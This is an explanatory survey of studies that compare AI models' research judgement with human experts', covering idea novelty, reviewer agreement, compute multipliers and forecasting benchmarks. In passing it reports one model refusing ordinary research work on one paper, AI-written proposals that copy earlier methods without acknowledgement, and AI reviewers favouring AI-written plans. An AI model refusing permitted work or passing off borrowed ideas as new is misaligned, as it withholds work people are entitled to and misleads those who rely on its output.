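In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas from the first study to 43 researchers, who carried them out without knowing who had written them. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code. The table compares the ideas' scores before and after the researchers carried them out.

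| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, which erased the AI ideas' advantage. The human ideas were then ahead on every measure, but with only 43 projects these final differences could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the human ideas were better.

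Some of the contrast may come from which ideas the researchers happened to carry out. The 24 AI ideas had initially averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the full study. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all human ideas. If these differences were due to chance in the original reviews, new reviewers would have narrowed the gap between AI and human ideas even without any experiments. This could explain part of the change in effectiveness scores, but probably not most of it.

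The people who carried out the projects did not ruin the AI ideas by changing them. They made about three changes per project to both AI and human ideas, all to details such as datasets and evaluation measures. In six AI projects, they replaced expensive human evaluation with automatic evaluation. One of those six proposals included judgements from native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer had praised as a potential major contribution. Leaving out all six projects did not change the conclusions. Reviewers also found the AI and human projects equally faithful to their original proposals.

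A bigger reason for the drop is that the second set of reviewers had evidence that the first lacked. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting that would be. One wrote of an AI idea, "This is pretty hard to predict." Afterwards, nearly all reviews discussed the actual results, and one reviewer pointed out that an elaborate method for producing empathetic answers was hardly better than a basic request for empathy. Reviewers also noticed weaknesses that they could have spotted in the proposals but seldom did:

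- comparisons with only the simplest existing methods
- measures that differed from those in earlier work, which made the results hard to compare
- high computing costs
- little reason to expect the method to work elsewhere

The scores before and after the work were only weakly related. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.16 among human ideas and −0.09 among AI ideas. For excitement it was 0.21 and −0.32. With 24 AI ideas, even the last figure is compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation to a very slight positive one. Noise in the reviews also hides some of the true relationship. If the average scores have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, a true correlation of ρ will appear as about

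r = ρ√(R₁R₂).

For example, if the reliabilities were 0.4 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.24. The first reviewers may therefore have had some foresight, but the data give no sign that they had much.

Excitement scores may have dropped because reviewers misjudged tractability rather than importance. They could have been right that a method would be exciting if it worked, but wrong about whether it would work. This would explain the falls in excitement and effectiveness, but not the fall in novelty, because whether a method is new does not depend on whether it works. The AI ideas lost about a point for novelty, while the human ideas lost nothing. Disappointing results may have led reviewers to rate everything else lower, or the first reviewers may have overestimated how new the AI ideas were.

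### Ideas that were less new than they looked

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) looked for unacknowledged borrowing in 50 AI-written research documents. They generated 36 new proposals with a slightly cheaper version of the system from the first study by Si and colleagues. The rest were four examples that Si and colleagues had published and ten papers by another system, The AI Scientist. Gupta and Pruthi told 13 experts to assume that the ideas were copied and search for the source, rather than asking them how novel the documents were. When an expert reported heavy borrowing, Gupta and Pruthi asked the researchers who wrote the earlier work to check.

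Those authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. In seven, the whole method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and in the other five, a large part of the method combined methods from two or three earlier papers. Another six cases, which would bring the total to 36%, remained unconfirmed, partly because Gupta and Pruthi could not reach some of the authors.

Two of the four examples from Si and colleagues were among the confirmed cases. One proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". Its method matched one in a 2023 paper, which called the same thing a weighted adjacency matrix, and that paper's authors confirmed the match. The reviewers in the first study had missed it, although 80 of their 298 reviews linked to earlier papers as evidence that an idea was not new. They spent about half an hour on each review and were not expecting a disguised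 copy.

Finding the source of a copied research idea seems to be harder for AI models than recognising the copying once they have both texts. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 known papers and tested whether AI models could detect the copying. When the models received both texts, they recognised about 89% of the copies. When they had to find the original with an academic search engine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 51% and GPT-4o 69%. OpenScholar, a specialised academic search system, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 copies they received. Newer models may search better, but the difference suggests that people judging novelty would benefit more from help finding related work than from a second opinion on the proposal.

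The 24% is hard to interpret because nobody searched human proposals with the same suspicion, so the study does not show that AI systems borrow more than people do. Experts told to look for copying may also see it too readily. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the earlier work lowered the similarity score by at least two points out of five. Even a close match does not prove copying, since the model could have arrived at the same method independently. This distinction matters little to a laboratory deciding what to work on, because a project that repeats published work is not new either way.

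### Human and AI plans for the same projects

An AI system can also plan a project that someone else has chosen. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, reports a study at Kavli IPMU, a research institute in Japan, that compared human and AI plans for eight research projects. Experts supplied a title, background and goal for each. A graduate student or postdoctoral researcher working on the topic then wrote a one-page plan, and three AI models from mid-2025 each wrote another. Four senior researchers and two newer AI models scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without being told who wrote them.

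| Reviewer | Average for human plans | Average for AI plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four human reviewers | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 3.47 | 4.41 |

The human reviewers gave the AI and human plans almost equal scores on average, but they preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects. One unusually thin human plan, which scored 2.4, pulled the human average down. Eight projects and four reviewers, who often disagreed, are too few to show that the two kinds of plan were equally good. Everyone scored the AI plans lowest on feasibility, timing and awareness of risks, which are also hard to judge from a proposal.

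People had chosen all eight problems, so the comparison tests planning rather than problem choice. It also does not show which reviewers were right. Liu and colleagues describe the AI reviewers' higher scores for AI plans as a bias, and there is some reason to agree. The AI reviewers gave the AI plans almost perfect marks for clarity and structure, and the gap was smallest for whether the methods suited the scientific goal. But the AI plans could also have been better in ways the human reviewers missed. Finding out would require carrying out both kinds of plan, as Si and colleagues did with research ideas.

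## Do AI safety researchers agree on which AI-written proposals are worth pursuing?

In 2026, ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals that an AI model had written for *TASTE*, which Baig and colleagues designed to test AI models. When two of the researchers compared the same two proposals, they preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. They agreed much more often when one of them felt sure after a discussion, but this was true in only a minority of cases.

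### How the proposals and scores came about

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a four-month research fellowship. They had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, work backwards from these to questions that might have prompted them. One question was what research would help when defences score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks in real use. The team dropped questions that were vague or gave away the original idea, added some of their own, and ended up with 45 questions.

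The model then wrote 80 proposals for each question. AI graders cut these to 20, and an AI agent chose three of those, with some human feedback. The agent favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones, because the team had found that such proposals tended to be better. This left 135 proposals, each under 300 words.

The ten judges had six months to four years of experience in AI safety, and four of them considered each question. Each judge first worked alone, scoring the three proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher) and rating their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements with their partners and revised their scores.

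To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each judge's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. They had told judges to concentrate on questions where an experienced researcher in the area would agree with them. Judges were therefore trying to some extent to agree with other experts, which makes the low agreement more surprising.

The overall score weighted the research question and the method about equally, so it does not measure importance alone. The three proposals for each question also address roughly the same problem, so comparing them tests problem choice less than comparing proposals for different questions would.

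### How much agreement depends on confidence

The table shows how often judges agreed about proposals for the same question. The number of comparisons, leaving out ties, is in brackets.

| Judge's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

If judges are equally accurate, 53% agreement means that they pick the better proposal at most about 62% of the time, according to the formula for estimating accuracy from agreement. This ceiling is imprecise because sampling error would allow anything from 50% to about 70%, even if all 370 comparisons were independent. Equally accurate judges should agree at least 50% of the time on average, so the 49% agreement after discussion is no evidence that the judges did better than guessing.

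Discussion therefore did not make the judges agree more overall. Baig and colleagues conclude that it still added information, because agreement among strongly confident judgements rose from 59% to 68%. Averaging partners' pre-discussion scores gave only 57% agreement. But with so few comparisons, either difference could easily be due to chance.

Discussion may also have changed which judgements counted as confident. A judge who learns that a colleague disagrees may become less sure, which would move the harder cases out of the "strong" group and into the other two. This would explain why agreement rose in the "strong" group and fell in the others, even if nobody's judgement had improved.

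Strong confidence after discussion seems to be a sign that outsiders will agree. All seven judges who expressed it agreed with outsiders more often in those cases than in their solo judgements as a whole, though for most of them this is based on fewer than ten comparisons. By contrast, the practitioners who predicted A/B test results were no more accurate when they were confident.

### From 68% to 77%

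For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident judge had scored at least two points apart after discussion. For proposals answering the same question, this filter raised agreement from 68% to 83%, based on just 18 comparisons. When judges had medium confidence, others agreed with them only 45% of the time, even when the scores were at least two points apart.

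To get more pairs, the team also compared proposals written for different questions. A few proposals appeared in too many of the pairs, one of them in 40 of 166, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs. The 92 remaining pairs cover 50 proposals, and 74 of the pairs compare proposals for different questions.

Often no other judge had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues compared a score for each proposal from judges outside the original discussion. The two scores could come from different judges. The higher-scoring proposal was the one the confident judge preferred in 77% of the 85 pairs without a tie. In their summary of the study, they report 83%, but that figure covers only the 50 of 92 pairs in which one other judge had scored both proposals.

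The 77% agreement also depends on which pairs the team removed to enforce the limit. Removing pairs at random gave agreement between 70% and 82%. Four proposals still appear ten times each, and agreement falls to about 70% without them.

Three judges supplied 79 of the benchmark's 92 preferences, and one of them supplied 38. Others agreed with this judge's strongly confident comparisons of proposals for the same question 62% of the time, compared with about 75% for the rest of the group. A model that scores well on the benchmark may therefore have learned what a few researchers like.

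### What happens to the unclear cases

A benchmark can leave out the pairs that nobody feels sure about, but someone overseeing an AI's research has to decide those too. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion, or 18%, came from a strongly confident judge. In the other 82%, agreement averaged about 44%. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time when they feel sure, as 68% agreement would imply if errors were independent, and are guessing otherwise. Their accuracy over all the comparisons would be

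0.18 × 0.80 + 0.82 × 0.50 ≈ 0.55.

So an overseer with the same judgement would do only slightly better than a coin toss across all the choices. The 77% applies only to the roughly one in twenty same-question comparisons that also had a two-point gap.

Judges can disagree because two proposals are equally good, in which case a mistake would matter little, or because they cannot tell which of two very different proposals is the valuable one. Their scores look the same in both situations. Some of the unclear cases are probably close calls between equally good proposals. Of the judges' 1,071 scores, 72% were 2 or 3, and the proposals had already passed through several rounds of selection, which tends to make quality more uniform. The same judges might agree much more if they had to separate these proposals from the ones that the AI graders rejected.

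A laboratory could still use people's confidence to decide where to spend effort, by acting on the judgements they feel sure about after a discussion and running pilot studies for the rest. With proposals like these, however, it would need pilot studies for most of the choices.

### Why the judges disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, sort 129 disagreements by main cause. The last column is an assessment of what might help.

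| Main cause | Share | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% | Experiments, and perhaps expertise |
| Different weighting of importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Agreement on priorities |
| One judge misread the proposal | 17% | More time |
| One judge did not know of earlier work | 9% | Expertise or a literature search |
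| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Clearer writing |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

One discussion shows why disagreements about priorities are hard to settle. Two judges compared proposals about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. One preferred a project that would simply check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model, because it seemed a sensible first step. The other found this too obvious and preferred a project that built on evidence that jailbroken models sometimes lie. Both understood the proposals, but neither persuaded the other. The first judge raised the other project's score to match but still ranked it second.

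More time, more knowledge of the literature, and clearer text and instructions could address at most the 37% of disagreements in the four smaller named categories. Resolving all of them would raise the initial agreement rate from 53% to about 70%. The actual increase would be smaller, because two judges who have both read a proposal correctly can still disagree about it.

The discussions offer a partial test, because a partner can point out a misreading or mention a paper that the other missed. Both pairs in each post-discussion comparison had that opportunity, but agreement between pairs still didn't rise. These mistakes may have mattered less than their share suggests, or each pair may have corrected some errors while also developing its own standards, as funding panels seem to do.

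Expertise might reduce disagreement in the largest category. Some judges assessed topics outside their specialism, and Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies match researchers to narrower areas. Evidence from grant review gives some reason to doubt that this would help, since subject experts at the Norwegian funders disagreed more than general panel members did. Two specialists who disagree about whether a technique will generalise may have to run the experiment to find out.

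### How the AI models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models on the 92 pairs. In the main test, each model received the judges' instructions and predicted which proposal a particular judge had scored higher. The team averaged each model's answers over both orders of the proposals, with and without the motivating questions. Fable 5 did best, with 60%, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was second, with 59%. The lowest score was 41%, and the average was 52%.

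These results are very close to guessing. A model that guessed on 92 independent pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best of 19 models guessing independently would be expected to score about 60%, so Fable 5's lead is weak evidence of skill. Its score also rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it scored 62% without the four most frequent proposals, which is some further evidence in its favour. It was the only model that improved with effort both when comparing pairs and when scoring proposals one at a time.

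Small changes to the test also altered the ranking. Claude Opus 5's preferences matched the judges' 62% of the time when it gave its own opinion, but only 51% when it predicted theirs. Kimi K3 reached 66% after seeing examples of the judges' scores and comments. However, models given such examples often relied on crude rules about which techniques a particular judge liked, which can raise a score without improving the model's judgement about research.

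The models' mistakes were partly systematic:

- **Order.** Swapping the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points on average. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower, even though the team averaged over both orders.
- **Fit to the question.** The instructions said to judge the proposals on their merits, because all of them answered the question well enough. When two proposals shared a question, 42% of the models' explanations still depended mainly on which answered it better. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points, but only 18 pairs were of this kind. Fable 5 went from 31% to 47% on them, which is still no better than guessing.

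Baig and colleagues also had five models compare the proposals in each pair on importance, tractability and novelty. The models usually preferred the proposal they rated more important, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.83. The judges' preferences correlated only weakly with the models' importance ratings (0.07 to 0.23) and more strongly with their novelty ratings (0.36 to 0.51), which hardly affected the models' own choices.

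The gap between the models and the judges may exist because the judges gave novelty more weight than the models did, or because the models are poor at recognising importance. It isn't possible to tell which from the data, because the judges never scored importance separately. If the first explanation is correct, a model could close much of the gap by favouring novelty, without getting better at recognising importance.

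More capable models did not reliably do better. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, at 51% and 48%, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The benchmark is small and could miss a modest improvement, but the study gives no clear evidence that general progress in AI had made models better at predicting these researchers' preferences.

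### Was the comparison fair?

Some readers of the study objected that the researchers could discuss the proposals and change their minds, while the models could not. Without discussion, the researchers' agreement was close to chance too, so the gap between 60% and 77% may be due as much to the procedure as to a difference in judgement. The team replied that a capable reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a staged conversation, and that the study had varied that time. They also agreed that it would be more precise to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked.

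Extra reasoning is a reasonable substitute for discussion if discussion helps mainly by making people think again, but less so if it helps by letting them hear what someone else knows. Nobody has reported how pairs of models with different information perform on the benchmark.

The selection of pairs also favours people, because every pair is one on which a human judge felt sure, and none was chosen based on a model's confidence. A fairer test would also measure how often researchers agree with a model's most confident preferences.

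Another objection is that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Judges had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, which comes to ten minutes per proposal. The models had no web search and wrote fairly short answers. Baig and colleagues largely concede that the judges had too little time. In a separate exercise, reviewers compared longer AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones. They preferred each kind about half the time and agreed with each other only about half the time. The team concluded that these reviewers would have needed more time and a discussion to give useful verdicts.

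The team had earlier tried something closer to real decisions. In December 2025 it entered two AI-written proposals, which it judged the best of 40, in the first round of selection for the fellowship. The people choosing did not realize that an AI had written them. One came last and the other 37th out of 74. The team thinks that reviewers with up to 30 minutes can find the best AI proposals comparable to human ones, and attributes this partly to the limits of quick review and partly to the quality of the proposals. Two proposals are too few to tell how much each factor contributed.

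Longer reviews might well produce more agreement, so 53% is not necessarily the most that experts can reach. But it may be a fair estimate of how often they agree when checking AI proposals in bulk. Researchers spent about 90 hours in total scoring and discussing these 135 proposals, which came from 3,600 that the AI system had drafted. Reviewing all 3,600 the same way would have taken about 2,400 hours.

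### Agreement without outcomes

Nobody carried out any of the 135 proposals, so the study measures whether researchers agree and cannot show whether they are right. Shared bias is a particular concern because the judges came from two organisations in the same research community, they measured proposals against what a mentor on the fellowship might suggest, and the selection process had favoured proposals similar to those that mentors had already written.

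This makes the models' scores hard to interpret as well. If the benchmark's preferences are correct in a share q of pairs, and a model picks the better proposal with probability m, making its errors independently of the judges', its expected score is

qm + (1 − q)(1 − m).

If the judges' errors are independent, 77% agreement implies that their preferences are correct in 87% of the pairs, and a score of 60% means that the model is right about 64% of the time. But if the judges share errors and their preferences are correct in only 65% of the pairs, the same score means that the model is right 83% of the time and has better judgement than the people who supplied the answers. The data neither support nor rule out this second case.

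To find out whether judges can pick the more valuable of two proposals, researchers would have to carry out both proposals in a sample of pairs. Thirty pairs would be enough to distinguish judges who are right 80% of the time from judges who are guessing. At the fellowship's scale of two people for four months, those 60 projects would take 40 person-years, and someone would still have to decide which results were more valuable.

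## Is AI research taste already better than that of experts, and by what measure?

Benchmarks that score models on agreement with expert preferences, such as the one by Baig and colleagues, penalise a model for disagreeing with the experts even when its judgement is better. Other tests published in 2026 score models against the measured results of experiments, how a project turned out, or what other researchers went on to publish. Judged by experimental results, one model has outperformed a group of experts at designing experiments for a given problem, but none of the tests shows that a model is better than experts at choosing the problem.

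### Reaching the same result with less computing

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and human experts the same eight problems in AI research and measured how efficiently they made progress. The problems are secret so that no model can have seen the answers, but the paper describes a similar, unused one. Participants receive about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and select 500 million to train a small language model. Every language counts equally in the final score, although there is over a hundred times as much Chinese text as Zulu. A participant might start by giving each language an equal share, then test whether removing spam or repeating the Zulu text more often helps.

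The participant, human or AI, only designs the experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful chip for training AI models. The final score comes from data the participant never sees, so nobody has to judge whether the experiments were good choices.

Jaffe and Sherburn express experimental taste as a "compute multiplier". For any given score, this is

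multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs.

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. The model got twice as much out of each hour of computing, so by this definition it has twice the expert's experimental taste. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the weaker attempt's final score and counts all 40 hours of that attempt.

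The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before they began, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two of them attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it could have anything from a slight advantage over the experts to needing less than a quarter of their computing time. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68, but its interval of 0.76 to 3.81 includes values below 1, so it may not have outperformed the experts.

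The comparison put the model at a disadvantage in some ways. The baseline was the best of about three human attempts per problem, while the model's figure is an average over six runs. Each run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, so the same money would have paid for about 32 runs. But human researchers can do better than the best of three people with 40 hours of computing. The experts also had to work through the coding agent. Opus 4.8 did about as well this way as when it wrote its own code, but the arrangement may have hurt the performance of people who are used to seeing the code more.

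The multipliers for single problems often differed by factors of ten or more. The average is a geometric mean, so a model could score 2.3 by needing a tenth of the expert's time on half of the problems and almost twice the expert's time on the other half. The rule for assigning a time to the weaker attempt also affects the multiplier. Suppose an expert reached their best score after 15 hours and then got stuck, while a model took 20 hours to reach the same score and went on to beat it. The multiplier would still be 2, even though the expert reached that score first.

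A direct comparison with the experts would also not show how far a model exceeded their best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the result into human terms, so the benchmark can measure improvements well above expert level.

How fast models are improving depends on whether one measures computing time or final scores. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before that. Their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. If extra hours bring diminishing gains, a modest improvement in the final score can be equivalent to a large increase in computing time.

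Neither the models nor the experts showed much originality on these problems. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model search the literature for the methods in 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a new major component. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined published methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified an existing component. So the benchmark mostly compares how well people and models choose among known methods, and it gives little evidence about which would be better at inventing new ones.

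### Research without a ready-made score

Researchers usually have to decide for themselves how to measure progress. To see how much the models relied on having a score, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four problems in which they told the model that a hidden score existed, but not how to calculate it, and withheld the data for checking progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly used held-out training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly.

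With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the score, so these figures probably understate how well the models would do against experts who couldn't see it either. The study did not test Opus 5.5 on the harder versions. If its multiplier fell by the same proportion as Opus 5.0's, it would be about 1.1, roughly level with experts who could see the score.

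Models did much worse when they had to discover a new method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the human-designed technique, a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars of computing. An agent could also show better taste than ours on this test by finding a method that outperforms the human one. But the test is demanding because it compares agents with a published success rather than a typical expert's attempt. The results are also early and cover only one technique.

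### Agents that choose their own experiments

Kanke came closer to testing problem choice by giving agents a recent paper and letting them decide what to investigate. Six models each read seven papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments working alone and five more as a team of several copies of itself. One model refused to work alone on one paper, which left 415 experiments. Before any experiment ran, the agents estimated the chance that its result would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked each set of five by how much each experiment deserved to be pursued.

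A separate AI agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last. Having outcomes for the low-ranked experiments avoids the range restriction that affects studies of funded grants.

AI judges rated 194 of the experiments, or 47%, as sound, valuable and new. In a separate review, AI models judged only 73 of these both non-obvious and more than a check of the original paper. Agents also tended to have the same ideas. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check of a mathematical argument, whether they worked alone or as a team.

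The evidence that the agents could pick out their best experiments is weak. An agent's top choice was the experiment that the AI auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick from five. But choosing the experiment the agent had written down first worked almost as well. The difference was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. The top choices were also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

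Part of the 38% may come from preferences that the agents and auditors share. Agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank them highly. The auditors also ranked obvious experiments higher, and they favoured experiments that had passed their thresholds, mostly because the evidence was clearer. An agent that chose safe, familiar experiments would therefore appear to have good taste by this measure.

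The forecasts have a firmer standard, because each result either passed its threshold or did not. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the result passed and 0 if it did not:

B = (1/n) Σ (p − o)².

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The agents scored 0.192. Using the pass rate from the other papers as the forecast for every experiment scored 0.240, so the agents had some foresight. However, a fresh copy of the same model forecast about as well after seeing only the paper and the experiment descriptions, so the agents gained no measurable advantage from also searching the literature and reading the paper's code.

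Models can also predict results in TasteVal to some extent. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts. Assuming that the last score would repeat produces some error, part of which is unavoidable because of random variation. The best forecasts removed about half of the avoidable part.

Neither forecasting test included people, so neither shows whether models predict results better than experts. Kanke also relied on AI models for every judgement of value. The three AI auditors, two of which had also proposed experiments, saw the results before giving their ratings. Kanke suggests a better test, in which agents and human researchers get the same limited budget and choose which of their own experiments to spend it on.

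### Next steps judged with hindsight

Anthropic compared models with its own researchers on a smaller decision, what to do next in an ongoing investigation. It examined sessions from early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Different Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

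Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview won 64%. With 129 moments, sampling error is about eight percentage points either way, so the later model probably did better than the researchers at these particular moments.

That does not make the model the better researcher, because the researcher had gone wrong at each of those moments. If a person and a model each choose a good next step 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the model will still choose well in 70% of the cases where the person chose badly. Judged on those cases alone, the model will look far better than the person, even though the two are equally good.

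To check whether the judge was biased, Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that a share d of all moments are detours, that the rest are strong moves, and that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview. Its overall win rate would be

0.64d + 0.20(1 − d),

which is above one half only if d is more than 68%. Mythos Preview would thus have beaten the researchers overall only if they spent over two thirds of their decisions on detours. Anthropic does not report how common detours were, and says that the test is not a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgement. It uses the result mainly to show that newer models are improving.

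Hindsight also gives the judge uneven evidence. The judge could see where the researcher's step led, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so any problems with it would not have shown up. But if the model suggested a good line of investigation that the session never touched, nothing in the record would show that it was right. The control group of strong moves makes it less likely that the judge simply preferred Claude's answers, though a milder preference could remain.

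### Matching what researchers did later

We might expect a model with good judgement to anticipate where a field is going. *IdeaTaste* tests this in four areas of computer science, including machine learning systems and automated research. Six AI models that could search the literature up to the end of 2025 wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. The study compared these with papers that human researchers published between January and August 2026.

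A language model split each proposal and paper into parts, including the problem, the proposed approach and the research plan, and checked which parts matched. The benchmark gives more weight to rare matches, since many papers have similar problems but few have similar plans. Human papers from 2026 don't often match each other either, so the benchmark uses their level of agreement as a reference. On average, the AI proposals reached 18% of that level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited.

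Under this standard, a model would get no credit for finding an important problem that the whole field had missed. The idea score measures how much of the human papers' content appears in the proposals, so an idea that appears in none of those papers adds nothing to the score. The citation score even falls when proposals draw on combinations of sources that no human paper used. A model could therefore do better on both scores by following fashion than by working on problems that the field will take up only in 2030.

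The results show that matching human choices is different from writing good proposals. Llama 4 Scout, an older model from Meta, matched the most human ideas, but experts rated it lowest, at 22.5 out of 100 overall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer but scored 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers.

Eleven experienced reviewers rated 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers without being told which was which. The table shows their average scores out of 100.

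| | Human papers | AI proposals that matched a paper | AI proposals with no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.7 | 57.6 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 66.2 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 54.2 | 46.6 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 39.2 | 37.9 |

*IdeaTaste* concludes that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. The feasibility and expected success scores support this, but the contribution scores do not. Contribution is the closest of these measures to importance, and reviewers rated matched and unmatched proposals almost equally on it. They seem to have thought the unmatched proposals were less likely to work but about as important.

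The comparison with human papers is also less fair than it looks, because researchers usually publish projects that worked well enough to write up, while the AI proposals had not been filtered this way. Reviewers identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, though they also suspected 39% of the human papers. If they disliked ideas that seemed AI-generated, hiding the source would have removed little of that bias.

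The review is evidence that these six models had worse ideas than people did. But the study did not test the strongest models of 2026, so it is weak evidence on whether a model like Opus 5.5 chooses problems better than experts do.

Citations offer another way to compare a model's judgement with what researchers did later. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which of four new papers would be cited most, and which papers would win awards. Citations are as imperfect a measure here as in the studies of grants, and measuring how quickly they arrive also favours work that others can use immediately. As with the match to later papers, a perfect score would show that a model can predict which work other researchers will pay attention to, whether or not the work deserves it.

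### When experts set the standard

Some tests ask whether models can do what a competent expert would do, so they can show only whether a model is still behind.

One useful skill is spotting a badly designed study before anyone pays for it. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,099 papers submitted to the ICLR conference into proposals by removing the results. They labeled each proposal sound or weak according to whether reviewers had given the paper high or low marks for soundness. Twelve models judged whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. In a second round, the models were told to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong.

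| Instructions | Weak proposals rejected | Sound proposals approved | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26% | 92% | 59% |
| Strict | 80% | 36% | 58% |

Under the standard instructions, the models approved 74% of the weak proposals. Strict instructions made them reject far more of the weak proposals, but also most of the good ones. The average in the last column, which would be 50% for a judge who guessed, hardly changed. On the whole, the strict instructions made the models approve fewer proposals without making them better at telling good from bad.

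The reviewers had read the full papers, so some may have given low marks because of disappointing results that the models could not see. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without results. Under standard instructions, the models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers judged weak. Only one researcher judged each proposal, and the study did not measure how well a second would have done.

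Models differed a good deal. GPT-5.4 rejected 65% of the weak proposals and approved 75% of the sound ones under the standard instructions. It recognised glaring errors but had trouble with subtler flaws. When Ho and colleagues paired 100 sound proposals with experiments that plainly did not fit their hypotheses, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Newer models have replaced all those tested, so the 74% is better evidence of a weakness to check for than of how lenient current models are.

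Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested more recent models on tasks from its own work, grading them by the standard it expects of employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

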